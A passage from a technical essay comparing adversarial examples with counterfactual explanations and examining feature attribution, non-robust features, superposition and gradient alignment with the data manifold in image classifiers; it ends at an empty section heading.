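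Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They reject the claims that adversarial examples are less useful as explanations because they change too many variables or because they could not occur in the actual world. One attack changes a single pixel, which is usually enough to make the network choose a wrong class. This change is visible and involves almost no variables, yet it explains nothing. Researchers have also printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier, so these images can occur in the actual world.

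The single pixel is a good counterexample to the idea that changing few variables is sufficient. The printed images are less convincing, because an attacker can make an input that looks nothing like the data the model normally receives. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) supports Browne and Swift with better evidence. It cites several studies that found adversarial examples on the data manifold, some of them made with generative models.

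Browne and Swift instead argue that the difference depends on what the variables mean to people. Someone refused a loan can understand "if your income had been £45,000", but a change in the redness of one pixel explains little. They think counterfactuals could explain image classifiers if they described changes in internal units that represent recognizable things. They invent an example in which a picture labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They admit that such units may be rare. Researchers have found a unit that responds to several kinds of sports balls, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

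However, changing meaningful variables is neither sufficient nor necessary for a change to be an explanation rather than an attack. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes a loan applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has. This is an attack even though everyone understands what a pet is. A generator can also turn a handwritten 4 into a 9 by changing only pixels, which mean little individually, and anyone can see what changed. The meaning is in the pattern of the change, which can't be read from the list of variables.

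### The true label

Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals mainly by whether the model misclassifies the new input. An adversarial example must be misclassified, because a model that classifies an altered image correctly hasn't been fooled, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

A perfect classifier, which gives the true label to every input that has one, would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two terms cannot mean the same thing. Given a handwritten 3, a search for a counterfactual might find a similar-looking 9, which the classifier would correctly label 9. This 9 is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example because the classifier has not been fooled.

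Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example is closer to ordinary use than one that counts any closest input with a different output. The broader definition would preserve the equivalence, and it is consistent if a perfect classifier can have harmless adversarial examples. But it drops the idea of an attack, which people introduced the term to describe. Freiesleben's definition also doesn't depend on intentions, unlike definitions that call a change an explanation if its maker wants people to notice it and an attack if its maker wants to hide it. Intentions are a poor test because an engineer may study an attack to understand a model, and a fraudster may study an explanation to deceive one.

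Another, smaller difference Freiesleben notes is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. If an explanation of a refused loan needlessly changes the applicant's gender as well as her income, she may conclude that gender mattered. Attributions offer some protection against this mistake. If the model ignores gender, its gradient for gender is zero along the whole path, so integrated gradients give gender no credit.

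Some inputs have no true label, either because experts disagree about them or because they are unrealistic, and by Freiesleben's definition these can't be adversarial examples. This exception could cover many references on the decision boundary. Even for a perfect classifier, the closest image to a 3 that it classifies as a 9 would be hard for people to read.

Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, apply the definition to a bank where a panel of experts can overrule the model. A change that flips the model's decision is adversarial if the experts would still reject the applicant, who therefore needs a change that satisfies both. They used four tables of personal data to compare three explanation methods with three attacks. The explanation method DiCE and the attack PGD usually did best at finding changes that the experts accepted. The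 other two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, often did better than the explanation method of Wachter and colleagues. Leemann and colleagues note that the attacks make larger changes than necessary, which would move the inputs further past the model's decision boundary.

The experiment simulated experts with a program that found the five most similar people in data kept back from the model, using only some of the variables, and took a majority vote. The result shows that an algorithm's name does not reliably indicate what it returns, but the exact rankings might change with real experts.

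Leemann and colleagues also trained models on data in which they had flipped a quarter of the labels. Accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but the changes the methods found tended to convince the experts less often. This fits the argument from the perfect classifier, because the same search returns more adversarial examples when the model is worse.

### Substitutes for the true label

Freiesleben concedes that true labels are often expensive or unknown, so a criterion that doesn't need them would be useful. But he gives a strong reason to doubt that a better distance measure could provide one. Adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any distance that matches human judgement should also count them as close, and the search will still find them.

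Zaher and colleagues disagree, claiming that their method penalizes adversarial directions because it measures distance by changes in the internal activations of robust models. But a small adversarial perturbation should change a robust model's activations little, so the method would count it as a short distance, as Freiesleben's argument predicts. If the method avoids such perturbations, that is probably because it searches only among a generator's images and starts from a path that ends at a real image of the desired class. The generator, the real image and the robust models all bring in information from outside the explained model.

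Oueslati and colleagues name plausibility as the property that adversarial images lack. But a photograph of an elephant with an invisible perturbation is still a plausible photograph of an elephant. It is implausible only as a picture of the class the model now predicts. Judging that requires knowing what the photograph shows, so in this case testing for plausibility amounts to checking the prediction against the true label.

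Freiesleben suggests counting a change as adversarial if it alters the prediction through variables that have no causal effect on the true outcome, such as the number of pets a borrower has. This could work for loans, where people know at least some of the causes. For images, it would need a causal model of objects, because single pixels are probably the wrong level for describing causes.

### Why an attribution cannot tell them apart

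The formula for integrated gradients doesn't use the reference's true label. So if the true label is what separates an adversarial example from other counterfactuals, you can't tell from the attributions whether the reference is adversarial.

In the linear example, let the reference lie 2% beyond the nearest boundary point, with 1.184 in the first variable and about −0.032 in each of the other 400. The model gives it a score of −0.08 and puts it in class B. If the true class depends on the same weighted sum as the model's score, B is correct and the reference is not adversarial. If instead the true class is A whenever the first variable is positive, and the other 400 variables are noise, B is wrong and the reference is an adversarial example. The model, input, reference and attributions are the same in both cases, with 20% of the attribution going to the first variable and 80% to the rest.

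No calculation that uses only the model, the original input and the reference can distinguish a counterfactual from an adversarial example. Measuring the distance to the reference, computing the entropy of the prediction there or choosing a different path therefore doesn't help. The distinction requires information about the correct labels, which can come from people, data or a second model. This information is easy to get when the perturbation is invisible, because anyone who knows what the original shows also knows what the reference shows, but it still comes from a person.

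Even the true label of the reference isn't enough to tell whether the attributions show a feature. Suppose a model approves loans for incomes of at least £45,000, while the bank's experts require £46,000. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the nearest approved input has an income of £45,000. The experts would refuse it, so it is misclassified, and it counts as adversarial if £15,000 is a small enough change. Yet the model and the experts both rely on income. Leemann and colleagues allow for such cases by repeatedly lengthening the change by 10%. Here, one extension raises the income to £46,500, which the experts would approve.

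If the model misclassifies the original image, an invisible perturbation can correct the mistake. The new image is not an adversarial example, because the model classifies it correctly, but the perturbation may still carry no information about the label.

Attributions divide credit for the change between the two inputs, so what matters is which label that change carries information about, wherever the reference ends up. Leemann and colleagues propose measuring the proportion of the change that falls on variables relevant to the true label. In the linear example, if only the first variable is relevant and the size of the change is the sum of the absolute changes, the proportion is 0.8/32.8, or 2.4%. Computing this proportion requires a list of the relevant variables. A bank might be able to draw one up for its loan forms, but nobody has one for the pixels of a photograph.

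## Whether adversarial perturbations exploit features

The small patterns in an adversarial perturbation can be features of the model, even though nobody can see them, if they carry information about the label. An attribution that credits them then reveals both features and sensitivity. Someone who rejects an adversarial reference because it reveals only sensitivity to perturbation assumes that these patterns carry no such information.

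Two possible data sets for the linear model with 401 input variables show the difference. In both, a typical input of class A has a value of 2 in the first variable and 0.05 in each of the 400 weak variables. A typical input of class B has −3 in the first variable. In the informative data set, the weak variables are −0.05 in class B. In the uninformative data set, they are 0.05 in both classes, so they carry no information about the label.

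| | Informative data set | Uninformative data set |
|---|---|---|
| Weak variables in class A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weak variables in class B | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of the first variable, realistic reference of class B | 56% | 100% |
| Share of the first variable, nearest boundary point, Euclidean distance | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the first variable, nearest boundary point, maximum norm | 2.4% | 2.4% |

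The nearest boundary point depends only on the model and the input, so using it as the reference gives the weak variables 80% of the credit in both columns. We need the data to tell whether that credit reflects features, as in the informative data set, or only the model's sensitivity, as in the uninformative one.

The realistic reference reflects the difference between the data sets because it comes from the data. In the uninformative data set, its score is −3 + 2 = −1, so the score difference to explain is 5, and the first variable gets all of it. In real members of class B, the weak variables would vary around 0.05. If they varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, their combined attribution would typically be within 0.4 of zero, and averaging over many references would bring it closer.

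### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define these terms by correlation with the label. They consider two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature in their sense is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0, which means that it correlates with the label.
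- It is robustly useful if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0, where the minimum is over all allowed perturbations δ. It then still correlates with the label after an adversary has changed every input in the worst way.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful and the second condition fails for every γ of 0 or more, so an adversary can reverse the correlation.

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not. A useful feature also counts as a feature for the purpose of explanation if the classifier's output depends on it.

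In the informative data set, suppose that both classes are equally common and that an adversary may change each variable by up to 0.098, the amount that flips the classification of the typical class A input. Suppose that within each class, the first variable has a standard deviation of 1 and each weak variable has one of 0.2. The first variable's correlation with the label is 0.93, and the attack lowers it only to 0.89. A single weak variable has a correlation of 0.24, but the sum of all 400 has a correlation of 0.98 because their random variation mostly cancels out. The attack changes the sum's correlation to −0.93. The sum predicts the class better than the first variable does, but it is a non-robust feature.

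Goh shows in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) that a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one can combine to meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. In the uninformative data set, the model's own score is such a combination. Its correlation with the label is 0.92 because of the first variable, and the attack changes this to −0.55 through the weak variables, which carry no information. Nakkiran (2019) goes further in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* and calls the definition vacuous, because every data distribution has non-robust features under it.

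Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such combinations, but argue that their experiments rule them out. The case for non-robust features therefore depends on those experiments.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn to classify ordinary images from adversarial perturbations alone:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on a set of photographs.
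2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next class in the list.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the label looks wrong.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels.
6. Test the new network on unmodified images with their correct labels.

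The table gives the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbations were small, with a Euclidean length of 0.5 spread over 3,072 input variables, or about 0.009 per variable on a scale from 0 to 1.

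The informative data set shows why the fixed rule makes a good test. Changing every variable by 0.125 moves the typical class A input to 1.875 in the first variable and −0.075 in the others, and the model assigns the result to class B. The typical class B input moves to −2.875 and 0.075, which the model assigns to class A. After the labels are swapped to match, a network can fit the new training set either by reversing the original relationship between the first variable and the class, or by using the weak variables' original relationship to the class. On unmodified inputs, the first rule is nearly always wrong and the second is nearly always right, so a network that beats guessing must have learned something from the weak variables.

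With random target classes, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its new label, so it can't mislead the new network in this way. But the perturbation can add a faint trace of a robust feature, such as a slight tint, that the new network can learn from. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten features known to be robust. It reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 with random targets but 6.8% with the fixed rule, which is worse than guessing. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) The 43.7% from the fixed rule is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from random targets, although it is lower.

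Another objection is that the new network copies the old one, because the old one determined which perturbation went with which label. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) treats the result as a case of a more general effect, in which one network learns from another's mistaken labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It can copy only what the old network had learned about images, and that helps on unmodified images only if it is information about the label. If so, the two accounts largely agree.

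Because the experiment uses a whole training set, it shows that perturbations contain learnable information on average, but not how much of any one image's perturbation is a feature. According to Nakkiran, the standard attack moves an image partly along features of the target class and partly in directions in which real images do not vary. An attribution that uses the attacked image as its reference would credit both parts.

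Ilyas and colleagues also argue that no explanation can be both faithful to a model and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on non-robust features. This adds to the worry that a realistic reference may leave out part of what the model uses.

### Perturbations without label information

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples can also exist without such features. The standard attack changes an image x step by step to lower the loss L(f, x, t), which is small when the classifier f assigns x to the target class t. Nakkiran trained ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights, and lowered this sum instead:

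L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here y is the correct class. The sum is small when the image fools f but none of the other ten networks. A pattern that carries information about class t would probably influence the other networks too, so the search avoids it. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with the fixed rule. The table also shows how often an attack on the original network fools a newly trained one.

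| Attack | Fools a new network | Accuracy after relabelling, correct labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum norm | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, Euclidean | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network scores well on the shifted labels if it has learned to give the visible content the wrong names, for example by calling every cat a deer. Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learn almost nothing beyond these wrong names, although the images fool the original network 99% of the time. This is convincing evidence that the perturbations contain no usable information about the target class. They may still strengthen patterns of the original class, since the second term of the sum favors that.

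When the perturbations came from the standard maximum-norm attack, the new network learned something from them, but it learned more from the visible content. How much a network prefers non-robust features evidently depends on the attack and the training.

Another example from Nakkiran has no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction for almost every test image. A network stopped after one pass through the data was robust. Fitting wrong labels can therefore make a model sensitive to variables that carry no information, as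 in the uninformative data set.

Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they claimed only that fixing the bugs in a model will not remove the adversarial examples that come from features, not that all adversarial examples come from features. They call this distinction "sensitivity vs reliance", which is close to the question about reference inputs.

### Which kind the smallest perturbations are

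If both kinds of adversarial example exist, it matters which kind a search for the nearest boundary point finds. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) confirmed the earlier results on CIFAR-10. Training on relabelled images gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. With Nakkiran's attack, the accuracies fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

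They then classified individual adversarial examples by how much the perturbation changes the predictions of four other networks, which have the same design and training data as the attacked one but different random starting weights. They divided the distance between these networks' averaged predictions for the original and perturbed images by the usual distance between predictions for ordinary images of the two classes. A value of 1 means that the predictions change as much as they would if the class had really changed. Crawford and colleagues call an example an adversarial bug if its value is near 0, meaning that the predictions hardly change.

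The table gives the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1 for a ResNet50 trained ordinarily and one trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly.

| Largest change per variable | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Bugs, ordinary training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
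| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs are most common among the smallest perturbations. A change of 3/255 fools the ordinary network on nearly every image, so the nearest boundary point in the maximum norm usually lies within that distance, where a large share of the successful attacks are bugs. Crawford and colleagues also searched for the smallest perturbation that fools the network by changing patterns the other networks respond to, and found that it averaged about 3.3/255. This counts against using the nearest boundary point as a reference, because minimizing the distance favours the perturbations least likely to involve features.

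The relabelling experiment succeeds with a standard attack partly because that attack uses its full perturbation budget instead of stopping at the decision boundary, and larger perturbations more often contain features.

Sharpness-aware training greatly reduced the share of bugs, but the average perturbation needed to change shared patterns stayed at 3.3/255, which suggests that bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues still expect a continuous spectrum between the two, so the cut-off of 0.1 was chosen for convenience.

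### Whether non-robust features help with other tasks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust features are real features. Security researchers can plant a meaningless pattern in training images that a network learns to associate with a class. The pattern then predicts the label but reveals nothing about the object. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn from images in other ways.

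They used another construction from Ilyas and colleagues, which changes a randomly chosen image until a trained classifier's internal activations match those for a second image. The changed image is then given the second image's label. An ordinary classifier produces small changes that look like noise, giving a non-robust data set, while a robust classifier produces visible changes, giving a robust data set.

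Li and colleagues trained networks on these data sets in four ways. One was ordinary supervised learning from labels. The other three do not use labels:

- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognize altered versions of the same image
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of an image
- diffusion models, which learn to remove noise

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original images. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was at least 0.79 for the robust data set under every training method, but fell as low as 0.31 for the non-robust data set. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for the non-robust data set was 0.65 with supervised learning but 0.14 with a diffusion model.

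Attacks also carried over poorly between training methods. An attack on the contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas an attack on the classification objective reduced it to 0.8%. A simplified version of the contrastive attack was more effective, though, reducing accuracy to 33.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

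This is good evidence that non-robust features are less general than visible ones, but it doesn't show that they carry no information about the label. A pattern that helps a supervised network classify new, unmodified images carries such information, whether or not a diffusion model can use it. To explain a supervised classifier, we need to know which patterns that classifier uses.

The test also puts faint patterns at a disadvantage. A network trained to fill in missing pixels may not learn to represent a 1% change in brightness, because getting it wrong hardly affects the loss. Contrastive learning randomly alters its images, often strongly, which may obscure faint patterns. In supervised learning, the labels direct training towards these patterns. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore be due to the patterns' faintness rather than a lack of information.

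### Superposition

Two papers from 2025 trace adversarial examples to how networks store information. Interpretability research often treats each concept as a direction in a layer's activation space. It calls these concepts features, though they may be unrelated to the label being explained. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, however, the network can store many more than 512 concepts by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

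The cost is interference. If concept i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, reading the strength of concept j from the activations gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other concepts i

The sum is small on ordinary inputs because few concepts are active. An attacker can make it large by slightly activating many concepts. If 100 concepts each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each concept's activation by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading. The arithmetic is similar to that of the 400 weak variables.

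In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 numbers, one per concept, into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how rare the concepts were in the training data. The rarer the concepts, the more of them a network stored, and storing more concepts than there are hidden units is called superposition. They then attacked the networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability mostly rose with superposition, but it dipped where networks stored concepts in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

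In a test of the reverse direction, training the toy networks on adversarial examples made them more robust and reduced the number of concepts per hidden unit. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

Nobody can directly count the concepts in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions at a time. The activations of robust ResNet18 models were easier to reconstruct than those of an ordinary one, which fits the idea that robust models store fewer concepts. A strong attack raised the average number of active directions in the last layer they examined from 126 to 351, but a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

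Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no way robustness could make activations easier to reconstruct except by reducing superposition. But the account of Ilyas and colleagues also predicts less superposition in robust models, because a model that ignores non-robust features has fewer patterns to store. Superposition would then fall as a result of robustness without having caused the original vulnerability. Separating these explanations would require changing superposition directly in a real network, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they can't do.

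In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues designed a toy task in which the correct label is always known. Each input contains numbers that count as evidence for each class, and the class with the most evidence is correct. A linear network must compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then predict the correct class. An attack succeeds only if it changes the prediction without changing the correct class.

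For example, suppose a network stores four classes in two dimensions, with class 1 as "right", class 2 as "up", class 3 as "left" and class 4 as "down". Evidence for a class then counts against the opposite class. If the evidence for classes 1 to 4 is 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, class 1 scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and class 2 scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the network correctly predicts class 1. Raising the evidence for class 3 from 0.1 to 0.25 lowers the score of class 1 to 0.35, and the network now predicts class 2 even though class 1 still has the most evidence.

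The network needs the evidence for class 3 to recognize class 3, but that evidence is irrelevant to whether class 1 or class 2 has more evidence. This perturbation is therefore neither a non-robust feature nor a meaningless quirk. Using the nearest boundary point in Euclidean distance as the reference would still divide the credit for "class 1 rather than class 2" equally among all four variables, with half going to the evidence for classes 3 and 4. With the all-zero reference, the evidence for classes 1 and 2 contributes 0.6 and −0.5, and the evidence for classes 3 and 4 contributes only −0.1 and 0.1.

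Stevinson and colleagues derive the most effective perturbation from the directions in which the network stores the classes, and find that actual attacks closely match it (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). This agreement is weak evidence for their account. In a linear network, the most effective perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and the attack also follows gradients, so the two should agree whatever causes the vulnerability.

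Changing the number of dimensions is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With the number of dimensions fixed, adding classes steadily lowered the network's accuracy under attack. Superposition causes vulnerability in this task, but mainly because the uncompressed network can compute the correct rule exactly, and a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples.

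The toy task suggests another reason why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence was correlated in a way that favoured a single arrangement, 98% transferred. The perturbation did not change the correct class in either case. Transfer is therefore weaker evidence of a feature than Crawford and colleagues assume in their measure, since networks trained on the same data can share the same interference.

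Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformer classifiers on real images, with a narrow layer just before the output. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predict how an attack changes the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Without a narrow layer, training that favours small weights raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 as the activations came to occupy fewer dimensions.

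These correlations show that the side effects of an attack follow the arrangement of the classes, but they are weaker evidence of why the attack succeeds. Any push from one class towards another also changes the scores of classes whose directions overlap with that push, and with only two dimensions the overlaps are large. In the ten-dimensional case, the attacks also succeeded, although overlaps between classes predicted little about those attacks.

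Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but that they have not shown it to be necessary. Superposition may be the main cause in networks with little capacity and matter less elsewhere, because an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. A search for the nearest boundary point does the same, so the pattern it highlights could be a non-robust feature in one image and interference or a quirk of the weights in another.

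## Whether gradients describe the model's behaviour on real inputs

Nearly every attribution method described so far multiplies the change in an input variable by a gradient. The gradient measures how the model's output responds to a small change in that variable alone. Such a change may never occur in real data, where neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together.

Suppose that two input variables always have the same value in real data, so the data manifold is the line x₁ = x₂. Three models with the scores x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 101x₁ − 99x₂ then have equal scores on every real input, so no test on real data can distinguish them. The table shows how their explanations differ at (1, 1), where each score is 2.

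| Score | Gradient | Attributions, all-zero reference | Attributions, nearest boundary point | Distance to that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| 2x₁ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| 101x₁ − 99x₂ | (101, −99) | (101, −99) | (1.02, 0.98) | 0.014 |

Each gradient is the sum of a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the manifold gives the model's response to changes that keep the input realistic, and it is (1, 1) for all three models. The perpendicular part gives the response to changes that make the input unrealistic, and it is (0, 0), (1, −1) and (100, −100) for the first, second and third models respectively.

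The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on the manifold, but the off-manifold part of the gradient still affects the individual attributions and cancels only in their total. Keeping the path on the manifold is therefore not enough to remove this effect. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) computes attributions along the path of a generative model and says that it does not prove the path stays on the manifold, but such a proof would not remove the effect in this example.

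With the nearest boundary point as the reference, the first and third models get almost the same attributions for different reasons. The first model's boundary point is a realistic input. The third model's is a hundred times closer to the original input, and reaching it requires giving different values to two variables that are always equal in real data.

### Measuring the split

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure the two parts on images. To know the manifold exactly, they generate the data themselves:

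1. Train an autoencoder on a set of images.
2. Decode random codes into new images, and label them with an auxiliary classifier.
3. Train the classifier to be explained on the new images.
4. At each image, compute how the decoder's output responds to small changes in the code. These responses span the tangent space, which contains every direction in which the image can change slightly and stay on the manifold.
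5. Project the attribution onto the tangent space, and divide the length of the projection by the length of the attribution.

The result is 1 for an attribution that lies entirely along the manifold and 0 for one at right angles to it. A random vector scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of dimensions of the manifold and d is the number of input variables. For handwritten digits with 1,024 pixels and codes of 10 numbers, a random vector scores about 0.1.

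On these digits, the fraction of the gradient's length that lies along the manifold averaged 0.31 for an ordinary classifier and 0.68 for a robust model. Multiplying the ordinary classifier's gradient by the input raised its average to 0.40. Because the squared lengths of the parts on and off the manifold add up to the squared length of the whole gradient, a fraction of 0.31 means that about 90% of the squared length lies off the manifold, and a fraction of 0.68 means that more than half does.

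In 600 trials, Bordt and colleagues showed participants the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of an attribution and asked which looked more structured. Participants chose the on-manifold part 580 times and never chose the off-manifold part. But Bordt and colleagues point out that a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, so a structured map may have nothing to do with the classifier. They therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

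Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can make no errors on test data even when its gradient is at right angles to the manifold for almost half of the inputs. During training on the digits, the gradient started out no better aligned with the manifold than a random vector, became aligned within the first steps, and then lost some of its alignment as the network fitted the labels more closely. Networks trained on random labels also picked up some of the manifold's structure, so alignment can come from the images alone.

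Bordt and colleagues say that the off-manifold part is not an explanation, even if the model responds to it strongly. This is a reasonable position when studying features, since a change that never occurs in the data can't carry information about the label there. It is less reasonable when explaining why an attack succeeds, because the attack on the third model above is almost entirely off-manifold.

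For their test on photographs, Bordt and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 through an autoencoder with codes of 144 numbers and trained the classifier on the reconstructed images. An autoencoder this small probably removes many of the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. If so, the classifier wasn't trained on them, and the results don't show whether the speckle in the gradients of a classifier trained on the original photographs is off the manifold or is a response to features. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether such noise reflects real learned features or the limits of the method.

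### Adding the same function to every class score

The three models above make different predictions on unrealistic inputs. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that gradients can differ even between classifiers that make the same predictions on every possible input.

A classifier usually turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

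pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), so no probability changes. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any function. For example, if g(x) is the sum of the pixels of x, each multiplied by the matching pixel in a picture of a microscope, then the gradient of g is that picture, and it is added to every gradient map.

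Suppose the linear model with 401 input variables gives class A the score f(x) and class B a constant score of 0. Adding 10 times one of the weak variables to both scores changes no predictions. But with the all-zero reference, that variable's attribution for the score of class A rises from 0.005 to 0.505. The nearest boundary point depends only on the predictions, so it stays the same, but the attributions also change when that point is the reference.

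The argument applies to any method that explains the score of a single class before the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret name several, including plain gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. The boundary-based integrated gradients of Wang and colleagues also use this score. The argument doesn't apply to the difference between two class scores, where g cancels, or to the predicted probabilities, which Pan and colleagues use. Nor does it apply to the gradient of the loss for class i, which is

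−∇fᵢ + Σ pⱼ∇fⱼ

Adding ∇g to every ∇f changes the first term by −∇g and the second by +∇g, because the probabilities sum to 1.

Srinivas and Fleuret add that gradients of the loss are also unreliable. A ripple of height ε and frequency m changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change the gradient by m × ε, which grows without limit as m increases. Integrated gradients mostly avoid this second problem. A ripple of the form ε·sin(m·xᵢ) changes the attribution of variable i by the difference between the ripple's values at the two ends of the path, which is at most 2ε.

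Explaining the difference between two class scores therefore removes the shift without any drawback, and it suits the question of why a model chose one class over another. It doesn't remove the off-manifold part, since 101x₁ − 99x₂ could itself be the difference between two class scores. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) applies the same approach to models that predict an angle by placing a point in the plane. Only movement around the circle changes the predicted angle, so the method discards the part of the output gradient that points away from the centre.

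Adversarial training doesn't remove the shift. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to guide an image generator, partly on the grounds that the gradients of robust classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation. But adversarial training lowers the loss on perturbed inputs, and a shift doesn't change the loss on any input, perturbed or not. A robust model and a shifted copy therefore have the same training loss, even though their class scores can have quite different gradients.

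The gradients of class scores often resemble the object in the picture, which is odd if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an accidental model of the data. If exp(fᵢ(x)), suitably scaled, is read as the probability density of images of class i, the gradient of the score points towards more typical images of that class. Srinivas and Fleuret tested this by training versions of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a penalty that brings the implicit density closer to that of the data, and another had a penalty that moves it further away.

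The first version had cleaner gradients than the ordinary network and the second had noisier ones, although the second was more accurate than the first (74.9% against 72.2%). A simple penalty on the size of the gradient worked about as well as the first penalty and reduced accuracy less (to 76.6%, from 78.0% for the ordinary network). This is fairly good evidence that how a gradient map looks depends on something other than how well the model classifies.

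### Whether large gradients mark the variables that matter

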